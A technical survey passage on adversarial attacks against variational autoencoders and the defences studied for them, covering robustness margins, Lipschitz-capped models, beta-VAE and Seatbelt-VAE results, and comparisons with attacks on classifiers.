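The encoder can stretch a very small perturbation by at most the largest singular value of $J_\mu$, and the decoder can stretch the result by at most the largest singular value of $J_g$, so the whole model can stretch it by at most the product of the two. For perturbations of any size, if the decoder has Lipschitz constant $a$ and the encoder mean has Lipschitz constant $b$, the whole model has a Lipschitz constant of at most $ab$.

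Such a bound holds against every attack, but it can be far larger than the actual amplification. It is exact only if the direction the encoder amplifies most maps to the code direction the decoder amplifies most, and in the linear VAE described earlier the opposite happens. For example, the pixel variance might be 0.01, and the data might have variance 4 in one direction of image space and 0.25 in another.

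| Variance of the data | Encoder gain | Decoder gain | Gain of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.998 |
| 0.25 | 1.96 | 0.49 | 0.96 |

The largest encoder gain times the largest decoder gain is 3.9, but no perturbation has a gain above 1 through the encoder and decoder together. The encoder stretches the input direction with little variance so that its code spreads across the prior, and the decoder shrinks that direction back.

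Lipschitz constants make the bound even looser because they cover all possible inputs. The encoder may be steepest at one image and the decoder at the code of another, and either worst case may occur at an input that no user would submit. Researchers usually bound a deep network's constant by multiplying the constants of its layers, which loosens the bound further at every layer for the same reasons.

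### Robustness for a random output

Almost any perturbation changes a VAE's reconstruction a little, so robustness cannot mean an unchanged output, as it can for a classifier's label. The encoder's noise also changes the reconstruction from one pass to the next. If the encoder's standard deviations form a vector of length 0.1 and the decoder has a gain of 1, two reconstructions of the same image typically lie about 0.14 apart.

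Camuto and colleagues therefore ask how likely the output is to stay close. In the general form, a model $f$ is $(r, \epsilon)$-robust to a perturbation $\delta$ at an image $x$ if

$$P\big[\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le r\big] > \epsilon.$$

Here $r$ is the largest output change the user tolerates, and $\epsilon$ is the required probability of staying within it. The $(r, \epsilon)$-robustness margin $R(x)$ is a distance in the input space, and the model is $(r, \epsilon)$-robust to every perturbation shorter than it. Camuto and colleagues mostly set $\epsilon = 0.5$ and measure the output change from the decoded mean of the clean image. Barrett and colleagues measure it from a second random reconstruction of the clean image, so the encoder's noise counts twice.

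The protection a margin gives depends on both $\epsilon$ and $r$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the output may change by more than $r$ in almost half of all passes, so an attacker who submits the same image five times could succeed at least once with a probability of nearly 97 per cent. In the earlier example, ten extra white pixels turned a 5 into a 6 and moved the image by only 3.2, so a model that meets the definition with $r = 4$ can still output the wrong digit.

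If $r$ is very small, on the other hand, the encoder's noise alone may break the condition. Camuto and colleagues derive the threshold

$$r > \sqrt{2\sum_j \sigma_j^2 \left\|\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right\|_2^2},$$

which holds approximately when the noise is small. They present it as a necessary condition. Their proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds $k$ times its average with a probability of at most $1/k$, and this establishes only that an $r$ above the threshold is large enough. A smaller $r$ may also work.

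### A margin from the encoder's noise

Camuto and colleagues then derive a lower bound on the margin. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a reconstruction of the unaltered image falls within $r$ of the decoded mean, and suppose that $p_0$ is above 0.5. For small perturbations,

$$R(x) \ge \frac{\min_j \sigma_j(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p_0)}{\|J_\mu(x)\|_F}.$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution; for $p_0 = 0.9$ it gives 1.28. The Frobenius norm $\|J_\mu\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the encoder's Jacobian.

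The encoder maps the clean image to a normal distribution of latent codes, and a fraction $p_0$ of these codes decode to an acceptable image. Perturbing the input shifts the distribution, and the proof bounds how far it can shift before only half of the codes decode acceptably. The proof makes no assumption about the decoder, so the bound must hold for the worst arrangement of good and bad codes. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart, the worst arrangement has good codes on one side of a flat boundary and bad codes on the other, with the boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the distribution is narrowest. The mean reaches this boundary, where half of the codes are good, after moving a distance of $\min_j \sigma_j\,\Phi^{-1}(p_0)$. To move the mean that far, an attacker must change the input by at least this distance divided by the encoder's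 gain.

If the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, $p_0$ is 0.9 and the Frobenius norm is 2, the guaranteed margin is 0.064. The largest singular value could replace the Frobenius norm in the proof and would give a larger margin. With 20 equal singular values, the Frobenius norm is about 4.5 times the largest singular value.

In the formula, the margin is proportional to the smallest standard deviation, but a wider cloud also spreads the reconstructions out, which lowers $p_0$. The table below shows how these two effects combine in the linear VAE, for one direction with a data variance of 4 and an output tolerance of $r = 1$. In this model one can also calculate the actual margin.

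| Quantity | Pixel variance 0.01 | Pixel variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the code | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Encoder gain | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| $\Phi^{-1}(p_0)$ | 9.9 | 0.68 |
| Guaranteed margin | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Actual margin | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The guarantee shrinks even though the cloud becomes ten times wider. The actual margin grows, however, because the whole model's gain falls from 0.998 to 0.75. The model with the wider cloud is more robust because it reproduces less of its input, including the perturbation.

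The theorem assumes that the perturbation changes the encoder's mean but not its standard deviation. Camuto and colleagues tested this with maximum damage attacks on 25 images for each of several VAEs, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), and found that most of the damage came from changes in the mean. The formula also treats the encoder as linear near the image, which is exact for ReLU networks if the perturbation stays within one linear region.

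Camuto and colleagues tested the formula by estimating margins with attacks. They started with a large budget, ran the maximum damage attack from several random points, and lowered the budget until the output stayed within $r$ often enough. Across five trained networks and 25 images per dataset, the estimates rose almost in proportion to the theoretical bound. On MNIST, they then added a constant of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's standard deviation, and the estimated margins at $r = 4$ grew with the constant. They did not run the matching experiment on the encoder's Jacobian because a training penalty on its norm made the models generate worse images.

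This kind of estimate is an upper limit on the true margin. It is too high if the optimiser misses a damaging perturbation, perhaps because of near-zero singular values. The formula gives a lower limit, so the true margin lies between the two, apart from any error introduced by the linear approximation.

### A guarantee set before training

The bound of Camuto and colleagues depends on quantities that one can measure only after training, one image at a time. Barrett and colleagues instead cap the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder before training, fix the encoder's standard deviations $\sigma$, and obtain a margin that holds for every input.

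The first of their two bounds takes three steps. The output changes by at most $r$ whenever the two codes lie within $r/a$ of each other, because the decoder stretches distances by at most $a$. The squared distance between the codes averages at most $b^2\|\delta\|_2^2 + 4\|\sigma\|_2^2$, where the first part comes from the shift of the mean and the second from the noise. Markov's inequality then limits the probability that the codes lie further apart than $r/a$. Requiring this probability to be at most $1-\epsilon$ and solving for the size of the perturbation gives

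$$m_1 = \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|_2^2}.$$

Suppose $r = 4$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and the noise has norm 0.1. If both Lipschitz constants are 1, the expression under the square root is $0.5 \times 16 - 0.04 = 7.96$, and the margin is 2.82. If both constants are 5, the expression is $0.5 \times 0.64 - 0.04 = 0.28$. Its square root is 0.53, and dividing by 5 gives a margin of 0.11.

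The second bound replaces Markov's inequality with a limit on the tail of the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared normal variables. This bound depends on the number of code coordinates and has no closed-form expression. The model's certificate is the larger of the two bounds. The table gives both for a code of ten coordinates, along with the margin $r/ab$ that would hold if the model decoded the mean and had no noise.

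| Both Lipschitz constants | Markov bound | Chi-squared bound | Margin without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.82 | 3.32 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.02 | none | 0.04 |

Noise lowers this guarantee but appears to raise that of Camuto and colleagues, because the two theorems make different assumptions about the decoder. Their theorem assumes no limit on how much the decoder can amplify a change in the code, so a neighbouring code could decode to anything. The only protection is that noise already spreads each input's codes over the neighbouring ones. The theorem here assumes a limit, so neighbouring codes decode to similar outputs even without noise, and adding noise only spreads the outputs.

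The certificate also requires the total noise to be small. In an ordinary VAE, a coordinate that carries no information has a standard deviation of about 1, so a single such coordinate makes $\|\sigma\|_2$ about 1 or more. With both constants at 5, there is then no certificate, even if the decoder doesn't use that coordinate.

Barrett and colleagues enforce the caps layer by layer, giving each layer of an $L$-layer network the constant $M^{1/L}$ so that the whole network has the constant $M$. For three layers and $M = 5$, each layer's constant is 1.71. Björck orthonormalisation, an iterative procedure, replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one whose singular values all equal 1, and the network then multiplies the layer's output by $M^{1/L}$. In most layers they replace the usual ReLU activation with GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups, because ReLU would shrink some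 gradients and so restrict the functions that a capped network can learn.

They trained small fully connected VAEs with ten-coordinate codes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. With $r = 8$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the margins they estimated by attack were larger than the certified ones in every case, often much larger. On MNIST, with noise of norm 0.1, the capped models had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE at every constant tested, and smaller constants gave larger margins. They also attacked the models to try to make them reconstruct a 7 as a 2. Larger budgets made the attack more effective against both kinds of model, but at any given budget it was less effective against the capped VAE.

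Reconstructions got worse as robustness improved, with the log-likelihood of reconstructed MNIST test images falling as the estimated margin rose. Barrett and colleagues found constants between about 5 and 10 useful. Smaller constants degraded the reconstructions too much, and larger ones left the models about as fragile as a standard VAE. For $r = 8$ and noise of norm 0.1, the formula certifies margins of only 0.22 at a constant of 5 and 0.05 at a constant of 10. A perturbation of length 0.22 spread evenly over an MNIST image changes each pixel by about 2 brightness levels out of 255.

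Part of the drawback of capping the Lipschitz constant follows from geometry. If two images lie 10 apart and the decoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1, their codes must lie at least 10 apart for the model to reconstruct both perfectly. Two codes drawn from a ten-dimensional standard normal prior typically lie only about 4.5 apart, so the capped encoder has to spread its codes well beyond the prior. Barrett and colleagues observed this spread in models with two-coordinate codes. Because of it, codes drawn from the prior often fall where the decoder had little training. Giving the KL term more weight pulled the codes back towards the prior.

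### Whether wide posteriors protect a VAE

Researchers disagree about how much a wide approximate posterior, meaning a noisy encoder, contributes to robustness. Camuto and colleagues regard it as one of two main factors, together with a small encoder Jacobian, and recommend the beta-VAE as a way to obtain both. They prove that the best posterior for a beta-VAE is

$$q(z|x) \propto p(z)\,p_\theta(x|z)^{1/\beta}.$$

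A large $\beta$ weakens the influence of the image, so the posterior widens towards the prior. Assuming noisier pixels has the same effect. An approximation of the beta-VAE objective also contains a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian that grows with $\beta$.

In experiments with $\beta$ at 0.1, 1 and 10, the models with larger $\beta$ had wider posteriors and larger margins across the whole MNIST dataset. According to the paper's main text, the norm of the encoder's Jacobian fell, as the theory predicts, although captions in the appendix describe an increase. The smallest $r$ that a model could satisfy without any attack also rose with $\beta$. If $\beta$ is too large, the reconstructions become so poor that the model is not robust at any useful $r$.

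Barrett and colleagues found that the encoder's noise made little difference once they had capped the Lipschitz constants. The two findings are compatible. Raising $\beta$ changes the posterior's width, the encoder's gain and the amount of detail in the reconstruction together, so the change in width may not be what enlarged the margins. The experiment with the added constant isolates width somewhat better, but the added noise was present throughout training. It therefore also pushed the decoder to change more slowly with the code, which would increase the margin by itself.

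*Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* poses a more direct challenge, because its attacks succeeded even on beta-VAEs with large $\beta$. The study attacked convolutional VAEs with 128-coordinate codes, trained on Fashion-MNIST, and limited the norm of the perturbation $\delta$ to 1. The targeted attack, run on 500 pairs of images, minimised the symmetric KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the altered image and the target. The untargeted attack, run six times on each of 50 images to give six perturbations, maximised $\|J_\mu\delta\|_2^2$, the squared distance that the code's mean would move if the encoder were linear.

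As $\beta$ rose, the latent distributions of the original and altered images were closer together, so the encoder became more robust by that measure. Yet the altered images still looked like the originals, and their reconstructions were still closer to the target than to the original by MS-SSIM.

The study's KL terms suggest why the two measures disagree. The average KL term, which limits how much information the code can carry about the image, fell from 15.1 at $\beta = 1$ to 3.9 at $\beta = 10$. At 3.9, the code can distinguish only about 50 equally likely images. When the posteriors of many images overlap this way, a move that is small in KL can be enough to pass from one picture to another. Over the same range of $\beta$, the negative log-likelihood on test images rose from 233.9 to 250.6 (lower is better).

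The choice of damage measure probably explains much of the conflict with Camuto and colleagues. Their margin uses an absolute pixel distance. As $\beta$ grows, the reconstructions of different images lose detail and become more alike, so replacing one with another changes the output by a smaller distance. Suppose the reconstructions of a shirt and a shoe are 10 apart at $\beta = 1$ and 3 apart at $\beta = 10$. An attack that replaces one with the other exceeds a tolerance of $r = 4$ in the first model but stays within it in the second. A measure based on whether the output looks more like the shirt or the shoe counts both attacks as successes.

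The study also tested attacks on NVAE, the VAE with codes at several levels of detail, using 15 CelebA face photographs and three targets for each. The attacks matched the target's codes only at the top levels, which hold features such as pose and hairstyle. The similarity scores below are MS-SSIM values.

| Measure | Top level only | Top 2 levels | Top 4 levels | Top 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
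| Similarity of original and altered inputs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of their reconstructions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Similarity of the reconstructions of target and altered input | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Latent distance between original and altered inputs | 270 | 281 | 328 | 803 |

When up to four levels were attacked, the altered photograph was almost identical to the original, but its reconstruction was more like the target's than the original's. Attacking eight levels produced by far the largest latent distance but the least damage to the image. Some of that distance may reflect the larger number of levels, but the result is another reason not to use latent distance as a measure of damage. However, a modified ELBO, which replaces some of the encoder's codes with codes from the prior, scored the altered inputs as more anomalous than real photographs in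 every version tested.

### Penalising dependence between coordinates

A beta-VAE pushes every posterior towards the prior, which loses information about the image. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, look for a penalty that makes the model smoother while losing less information. They trace the vulnerability to the two gains in the chain rule and attribute both to what they call lookup-table behaviour. If the encoder is almost noiseless, the decoder can assign unrelated images to neighbouring codes, and it gets no training in the regions between the narrow posteriors. An attacker who moves a code into one of these regions can get an arbitrary output.

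Their remedy concerns the aggregate posterior $q(z)$, the average of the encoder's distributions over all training images. The total correlation measures how far its coordinates are from being independent:

$$\mathrm{TC} = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

Suppose a code has two coordinates, and half of the images have codes very near $(1, 1)$ and the other half very near $(-1, -1)$. Each coordinate is near $1$ for half of the images and near $-1$ for the other half. If the coordinates were independent, a quarter of the codes would be near each of the four corners $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, but there are none near $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. The total correlation is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and a penalty on it encourages the encoder to use the two empty corners.

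The beta-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation term by $\beta$. It does not force each posterior towards the prior, so reconstructions degrade less than in a beta-VAE. But the penalty cannot remove every gap. If the codes occupy all four corners equally, the total correlation is zero even though the space between the corners is empty.

Willetts and colleagues ran latent attacks on beta-TCVAEs trained on simple shapes, rendered chairs and 3D face models. The attack's final loss, which is higher when the attack fails to match the target, rose substantially as $\beta$ increased from 1, but in many cases fell again when $\beta$ became too large.

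They then extended the idea to VAEs with several layers of codes. Adding the penalty to a simple chain of layers did not help. In such a chain, only the bottom layer feeds the image, and they suspect that an attacker needs to control nothing else. They therefore built the Seatbelt-VAE, whose decoder receives the codes of all layers. Its training objective is the usual ELBO minus

$$(\beta - 1)\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z^L)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z^L_j)\Big),$$

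where $z^L$ is the code of the top layer. With a single layer it is the same model as a beta-TCVAE.

Willetts and colleagues ran 500 attacks for each trained model and type of attack, combining ten image pairs with 50 penalties on distortion. The three types were a latent attack using KL divergence, a latent attack using a Wasserstein distance, and an output attack. The latent attacks targeted all layers at once, which worked better than attacking only the top or bottom layer. On chairs and faces, the KL attack's loss against a four-layer Seatbelt-VAE grew by a factor of about ten million at the largest values of $\beta$, but the negative log-likelihood of the target image, computed from the attacked code, only doubled. The negative log-likelihood is the better guide to what a viewer would see because it comes from the decoder's output.

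A poor reconstruction is also unlikely to match the target, so Willetts and colleagues checked whether the attacks failed only because the models reconstructed inputs less accurately. They compared the L2 distance between targets and attacked outputs and concluded that the loss of quality did not explain the failure. As $\beta$ increased, the Seatbelt-VAE's reconstructions deteriorated more slowly than those of the single-layer model.

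They also measured a classifier's accuracy on the output of an attacked model. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after a latent attack whose target was an image with a different label.

| Dataset and classifier input | Standard VAE | beta-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, reconstruction | 67%, 13% | 64%, 36% | 67%, 41% |
| SVHN, latent code | 72%, 15% | 69%, 46% | 78%, 57% |
| CIFAR10, reconstruction | 44%, 7% | 42%, 32% | 41%, 34% |
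| CIFAR10, latent code | 57%, 16% | 49%, 26% | 48%, 39% |

The Seatbelt-VAE kept the highest accuracy under attack in all four rows. Most of the improvement on reconstructions came from the single-layer penalty, with the extra layers adding 2 to 5 percentage points. On latent codes, the extra layers added 11 to 13 points. Attacks also succeed against NVAE, which has many layers, and this is consistent with depth alone giving little protection.

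Willetts and colleagues noticed that the attacker's perturbations of Seatbelt-VAE inputs stayed small. They attribute this to the model's robustness, which left the optimiser with no useful direction in which to change the input. The perturbations would also stay small if the optimiser had lost its gradient. Their attacks all used one optimisation method, so the experiments cannot fully separate the two explanations.

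### The directions that move the code most

An attacker can also use the chain rule to choose the direction in which to change the input. In *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, Khan and Storkey (2023) describe the encoder's local behaviour with a matrix $G$. They call it a pullback metric because it measures an input change by how far it moves the code. A small perturbation $\delta$ moves the code by a squared distance of about $\delta^T G\,\delta$.

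The code is $z = \mu + \epsilon\odot\sigma$, so a perturbation changes it through both the mean and the standard deviation. When one squares this change and averages over the noise, the mixed terms vanish, because $\epsilon$ has mean 0, and the terms in $\epsilon^2$ average to 1. The result is

$$G = J_\mu^T J_\mu + J_\sigma^T J_\sigma.$$

The direction that moves the code furthest is the eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue, and the square root of that eigenvalue is the gain. Suppose an encoder's mean has the two-pixel Jacobian used earlier to introduce gain, with entries 1.6 and 1.4, and its standard deviation is constant. Then

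$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 4.52 & 4.48 \\ 4.48 & 4.52 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues, 9 and 0.04, are the squares of the gains of 3 and 0.2 found earlier. The larger the ratio between the eigenvalues, the more an attacker gains by knowing the right direction.

The untargeted attack in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* searches for nearly the same direction but omits the standard-deviation term. The omission probably makes little difference in many models, since Camuto and colleagues found that most damage comes through the mean.

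Khan and Storkey illustrated the attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by moving images along the top eigenvector by steps of 0.5233 and 0.7443. The images looked almost unchanged, but their reconstructions changed considerably. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the larger step has a root-mean-square size of about 7 brightness levels out of 255. That step is more than three times the margin of 0.22 that Barrett and colleagues' formula certifies for a capped model with both constants at 5.

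The direction that moves the code most need not be the one that damages the image most. In the linear VAE with two directions, the encoder has a gain of 1.96 where the data vary little and 0.50 where they vary a lot. The top eigenvector therefore points along the first direction, although the second moves the output slightly further. Khan and Storkey also define a version that takes the decoder into account,

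$$G = J_\mu^T\,\big(J_g^T J_g\big)\,J_\mu,$$

which measures how far the output moves when the model decodes the mean. Its largest eigenvalue is the square of the whole model's gain, so it avoids the slack in multiplying the two largest gains. It still describes only very small perturbations. At a larger distance, the encoder or decoder may bend, and another direction may become more damaging.

Khan and Storkey propose measuring robustness with scores based on the eigenvalues of $G$, and report that these scores correlate with $\beta$ in beta-VAEs. Because a large $\beta$ blurs the reconstructions, they suggest mixup training as another way to fill the gaps between codes. Mixup adds weighted averages of pairs of training images to the training task. The encoder learns to place each average in the empty region between the two images' codes, and the decoder learns to reproduce the average.

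A model that does this perfectly has a gain of 1 along the straight line between the two images, so its reconstruction fades gradually from one to the other. The training therefore constrains the encoder between training images, which the ordinary loss does not do. Khan and Storkey report that mixup improved their robustness scores without much effect on reconstruction quality. An attacker can still move off those lines, since a damaging perturbation rarely points straight at another training image.

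## How attacks on reconstruction differ from attacks on classifiers

Gain also matters for classifiers, but it acts on a score instead of an image. A two-class classifier computes a number called the logit, and its label flips when the logit crosses zero. Suppose the logit of an MNIST classifier has a slope of 0.1, up or down, in each of the 784 pixels. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that moves the logit toward the other class changes the logit by $784 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or about 7.8, which can turn one confident answer into the opposite one. If an autoencoder copies its input perfectly, the same perturbation changes each output pixel by 0.1, and the viewer sees a slightly grainy version of the right digit.

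The two tasks also differ in which input changes should affect the output. A digit classifier should ignore slant, thickness and brightness, so a change of label is an error unless the digit has changed. A reconstruction should preserve all of these, which is why definitions such as $(r, \epsilon)$-robustness allow the output to move a little. A classifier fails as soon as a wrong class's score passes the correct one's, but an attacker who wants an SVHN photograph to be reconstructed as a different image has to bring 3,072 output values close to the target's. The latent code makes this easier because the decoder computes all of those values from a much shorter list of numbers.

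### The first comparison of the two tasks

Tabacof and colleagues ran similar attacks on autoencoders and classifiers in 2016. They trained a VAE and a deterministic autoencoder on each of two datasets, MNIST and SVHN. The MNIST autoencoders were fully connected, with codes of 20 numbers, and the SVHN autoencoders were convolutional, with codes of 100. They drew 25 random pairs of original and target images and ran a latent attack on each pair with 100 values of the penalty constant $C$, spaced logarithmically from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{20}$. The attack used the KL divergence for VAEs and the L2 distance for deterministic codes. Because a VAE's reconstructions are random, they averaged each VAE measurement over 100 draws.

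Perturbations of the size that fools classifiers barely changed the reconstructions, and producing near-copies of the target required heavy distortion of the input. By tuning $C$ by hand, Tabacof and colleagues could find compromises in which the altered image still resembled the original and the output approached the target. The output's distance from the target fell almost in a straight line as the input distortion grew, without the sudden jump they had hoped to see, then levelled off at a "hinge" where the altered image's code essentially matched the target's. Reaching the hinge took slightly more distortion for VAEs than for deterministic autoencoders, and much more for MNIST than for SVHN.

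A straight line shows that the gain is roughly constant, but the gain can still be high. These curves levelled off well before the perturbation equalled the whole difference between the two images, which a perfect copier's line would not do, so the outputs moved towards the target faster than the inputs did. A line that reaches zero at half the full distortion has an AUDDC of 25, about what Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues later measured for a plain VAE. Such a model amplifies the attacker's changes, but a perturbation half as large as the difference between two digits is still easy to see.

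### The logit argument

For the classifiers, Tabacof and colleagues again varied $C$ and recorded the probabilities of the original class and the target class, which was 4 on MNIST and 0 on SVHN. This time they saw a sudden jump in the probabilities. When they converted each probability $p$ to a logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logits followed another nearly straight line.

The table shows the effect for two classes. It lists the target class's probability, $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, as an attack raises the logit $\ell$ from $-4$ to 4 in equal steps.

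| Logit | -4 | -3 | -2 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.982 |

The first two steps raise the probability by 0.10, and the two steps around zero raise it by 0.46. Even if each step requires the same amount of input distortion, the probability appears to jump.

This normalisation explains the shape of the curve, because it turns proportional changes in the logit into much larger changes in probability. Tabacof and colleagues conclude from this that it helps the attacker, but it preserves the order of the scores, so the label flips at the same perturbation with or without it. The classifier is easy to fool because the logit changes quickly relative to its starting value, and because the attack counts as a success once the target's score is the highest. An attack on an autoencoder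 would also succeed suddenly, somewhere along the straight line, if success meant that the output was closer to the target than to the original.

The number of values to match is not the whole explanation either, because attackers can steer many numbers at once in a classifier too. In earlier work cited by Tabacof and colleagues, Sabour and colleagues showed that a perturbation can manipulate a classifier's internal representations as well as its label.

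### Fooling a classifier that reads the latent code

Kos and colleagues combined the two tasks by attacking a digit classifier they had trained on the latent codes of an MNIST VAE-GAN. The classifier was right on 98 per cent of validation images. They then perturbed images to make it predict a chosen digit. Its accuracy fell to 0 per cent for nine of the ten target digits and to 2 per cent for the other, and nearly all of its wrong predictions were the chosen digit.

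The decoder often produced something else. The extra pass through the model described earlier, which Kos and colleagues call a feedback loop, reveals this because the classifier then classifies the decoder's output. A perturbation that fooled only the classifier may no longer work after this pass, and Kos and colleagues report that the loop improved the classifier's accuracy under attack by 60 per cent on average.

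The table compares the classifier attack with a latent attack aimed at the average code of all training images of the target digit. It shows how often the digit changed after the loop and how often it became the target, averaged over the nine possible original digits.

| Target | Classifier attack: digit changed | Classifier attack: target reached | Latent attack: digit changed | Latent attack: target reached |
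|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 75% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 | 76% | 0% | 85% | 81% |
| 8 | 22% | 4% | 74% | 66% |

The latent attack did better in every comparison. On MNIST, the classifier attack changed the inputs by a mean L2 distance of 3.36, compared with 2.96 for the latent attack, so a smaller perturbation does not explain its failures. On SVHN, Kos and colleagues found no penalty setting that made the classifier attack effective.

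A classifier's boundary can lie far from the codes that the decoder turns into a clear digit. Suppose the codes of 9s cluster around $-3$ on some coordinate, those of 4s cluster around $+3$, and the classifier's boundary is at 0. Moving a 9's code to $+0.5$ may be enough for the classifier to label it a 4 with high confidence, but the decoder may turn that code into a blend of the two digits. A latent attack therefore tries to move the code to around $+3$, where the 4s cluster. Kos and colleagues add that the classifier sometimes misclassifies codes of inputs far from the training data with high confidence, and that the decoder fails to produce a plausible image from such codes.

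### Replacing an image and ruining it

When the classifier attack targeted a 4, it changed the digit in three quarters of cases but never produced a 4. One reason why choosing the replacement is harder than ruining the original may be that it requires moving the code in directions where the encoder has low gain. Suppose an encoder has a gain of 3 in one direction and 0.2 in another, and the target's code lies 1 unit away along each. Reaching it takes an input change of 0.33 in the first direction and 5 in the second, for a total length of about 5.0. Moving the code the same distance, 1.4, in the first direction alone takes a change of only 0.47, which is enough for an attacker who doesn't need to reach a particular target.

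Tabacof and colleagues claim that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers, but all the attacks they report tried to make the output match a particular image. They set their output attack aside because it only blurred the reconstruction, though blurring may be a success if the goal is to ruin the picture.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that papers proposing a defence for classifiers usually report untargeted attacks, because a model that resists those also resists targeted ones, but the reverse does not hold. By that standard, an experiment that tests only replacement, a targeted attack, cannot establish that autoencoders are robust in general.

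GRILL gives evidence that weak optimisation made autoencoders look more robust than they are. Its attack maximises damage without aiming for a particular output, so this evidence weakens the general claim but does not show that attackers can choose what the model reconstructs instead. Ramanaik and colleagues note that vanishing gradients had already made quantised classifiers, whose weights are rounded to a few values, look more robust than they were. The fixes for those classifiers do not work for autoencoders because they depend on normalised class probabilities, which autoencoders do not produce.

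In the separate attacks on NVAE described earlier, almost invisible changes to the input moved the reconstructions closer to the target's reconstruction than to the original's. The near-linear trade-off found in 2016 is therefore not a general property of VAEs. But the attacked reconstructions only partly resembled the targets. The early conclusion holds up reasonably well for attacks that aim to cleanly replace one image with another, but poorly for attacks that aim to disrupt the reconstruction.

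### Brittle features in models trained without labels

A well-known explanation of classifier fragility locates the cause in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain patterns that are highly predictive of the label but brittle, meaning that a small perturbation can reverse them. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let a feature $f$ be a number computed from the image. The feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each image:

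$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

For example, suppose every image in one class contains a faint checkerboard that raises half of the 784 pixels by 0.01 and lowers the rest by 0.01, and every image in the other class contains the inverse pattern. If nothing else in the images resembles a checkerboard, the pattern predicts the label perfectly. An attacker can invert it by shifting each pixel by 0.02. Training a classifier only for accuracy encourages it to use this pattern, even though no viewer would notice it.

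Training gives an autoencoder much less pressure than a classifier to respond to the faint checkerboard, because leaving it out of a reconstruction adds only $784 \times 0.01^2$, or 0.078, to the squared error. A linear VAE with a pixel variance of 1 would not encode the checkerboard at all. With a pixel variance of 0.01, it would preserve the checkerboard, but inverting the pattern in the input would then produce an equally faint inverted pattern in the output, which is harmless.

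Brittle features could still damage a reconstruction if the encoder used a faint pattern to infer a large feature of the image. Suppose the checkerboard's orientation always distinguished 3s from 8s in the training data. An encoder could then infer the digit from the pattern instead of the strokes, and the pixel-level loss would not prevent this because the model would still reconstruct every training image well. Inverting the pattern on a 3 would then make the model reconstruct an 8.

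In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the brittle features that classifiers use also help models trained without labels. They started from random noise and adjusted it until its internal representation in a classifier matched that of a real image. This produced noise-like images containing brittle features when the classifier was ordinary, and recognisable images containing robust features when it had been trained on attacked images.

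They then trained four kinds of model on each set: a supervised classifier, a masked autoencoder, a diffusion model and a contrastive model, which learns to give similar codes to altered versions of the same image. To score the features each model had learned, they trained a linear classifier on them and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary training images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score of the four models was 0.307 for brittle features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, brittle features scored 0.645 with supervised training but 0.141 with a diffusion model.

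Li and colleagues also extracted brittle features from the three models trained without labels, since features taken from a supervised classifier might naturally suit supervised learning best. These features did not carry over to other kinds of training either. Perturbations also transferred poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when the architecture was the same, though they transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures. Li and colleagues describe brittle features as shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

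Training without labels did not make the models robust, however. When Li and colleagues attacked the linear classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, changing each pixel by up to 4/255, accuracy was very low for every kind of training, though slightly better for the masked autoencoder and the diffusion model. The original theory does not carry over directly, because the patterns that mislead a classifier are mostly useless to a model that restores images. An autoencoder may have brittle shortcuts of its own, but Li and colleagues measured only how well the learned features predict labels, so whether such shortcuts damage reconstructions is an open question.

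### Classifiers built from generative models

If reconstruction is harder to attack than classification, one could try to classify images by reconstructing them. A generative classifier models how images of each class arise and applies Bayes' rule,

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x|y')\,p(y')},$$

so it picks the class that best explains the image. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns $p(y|x)$ directly and can use any pattern that separates the classes.

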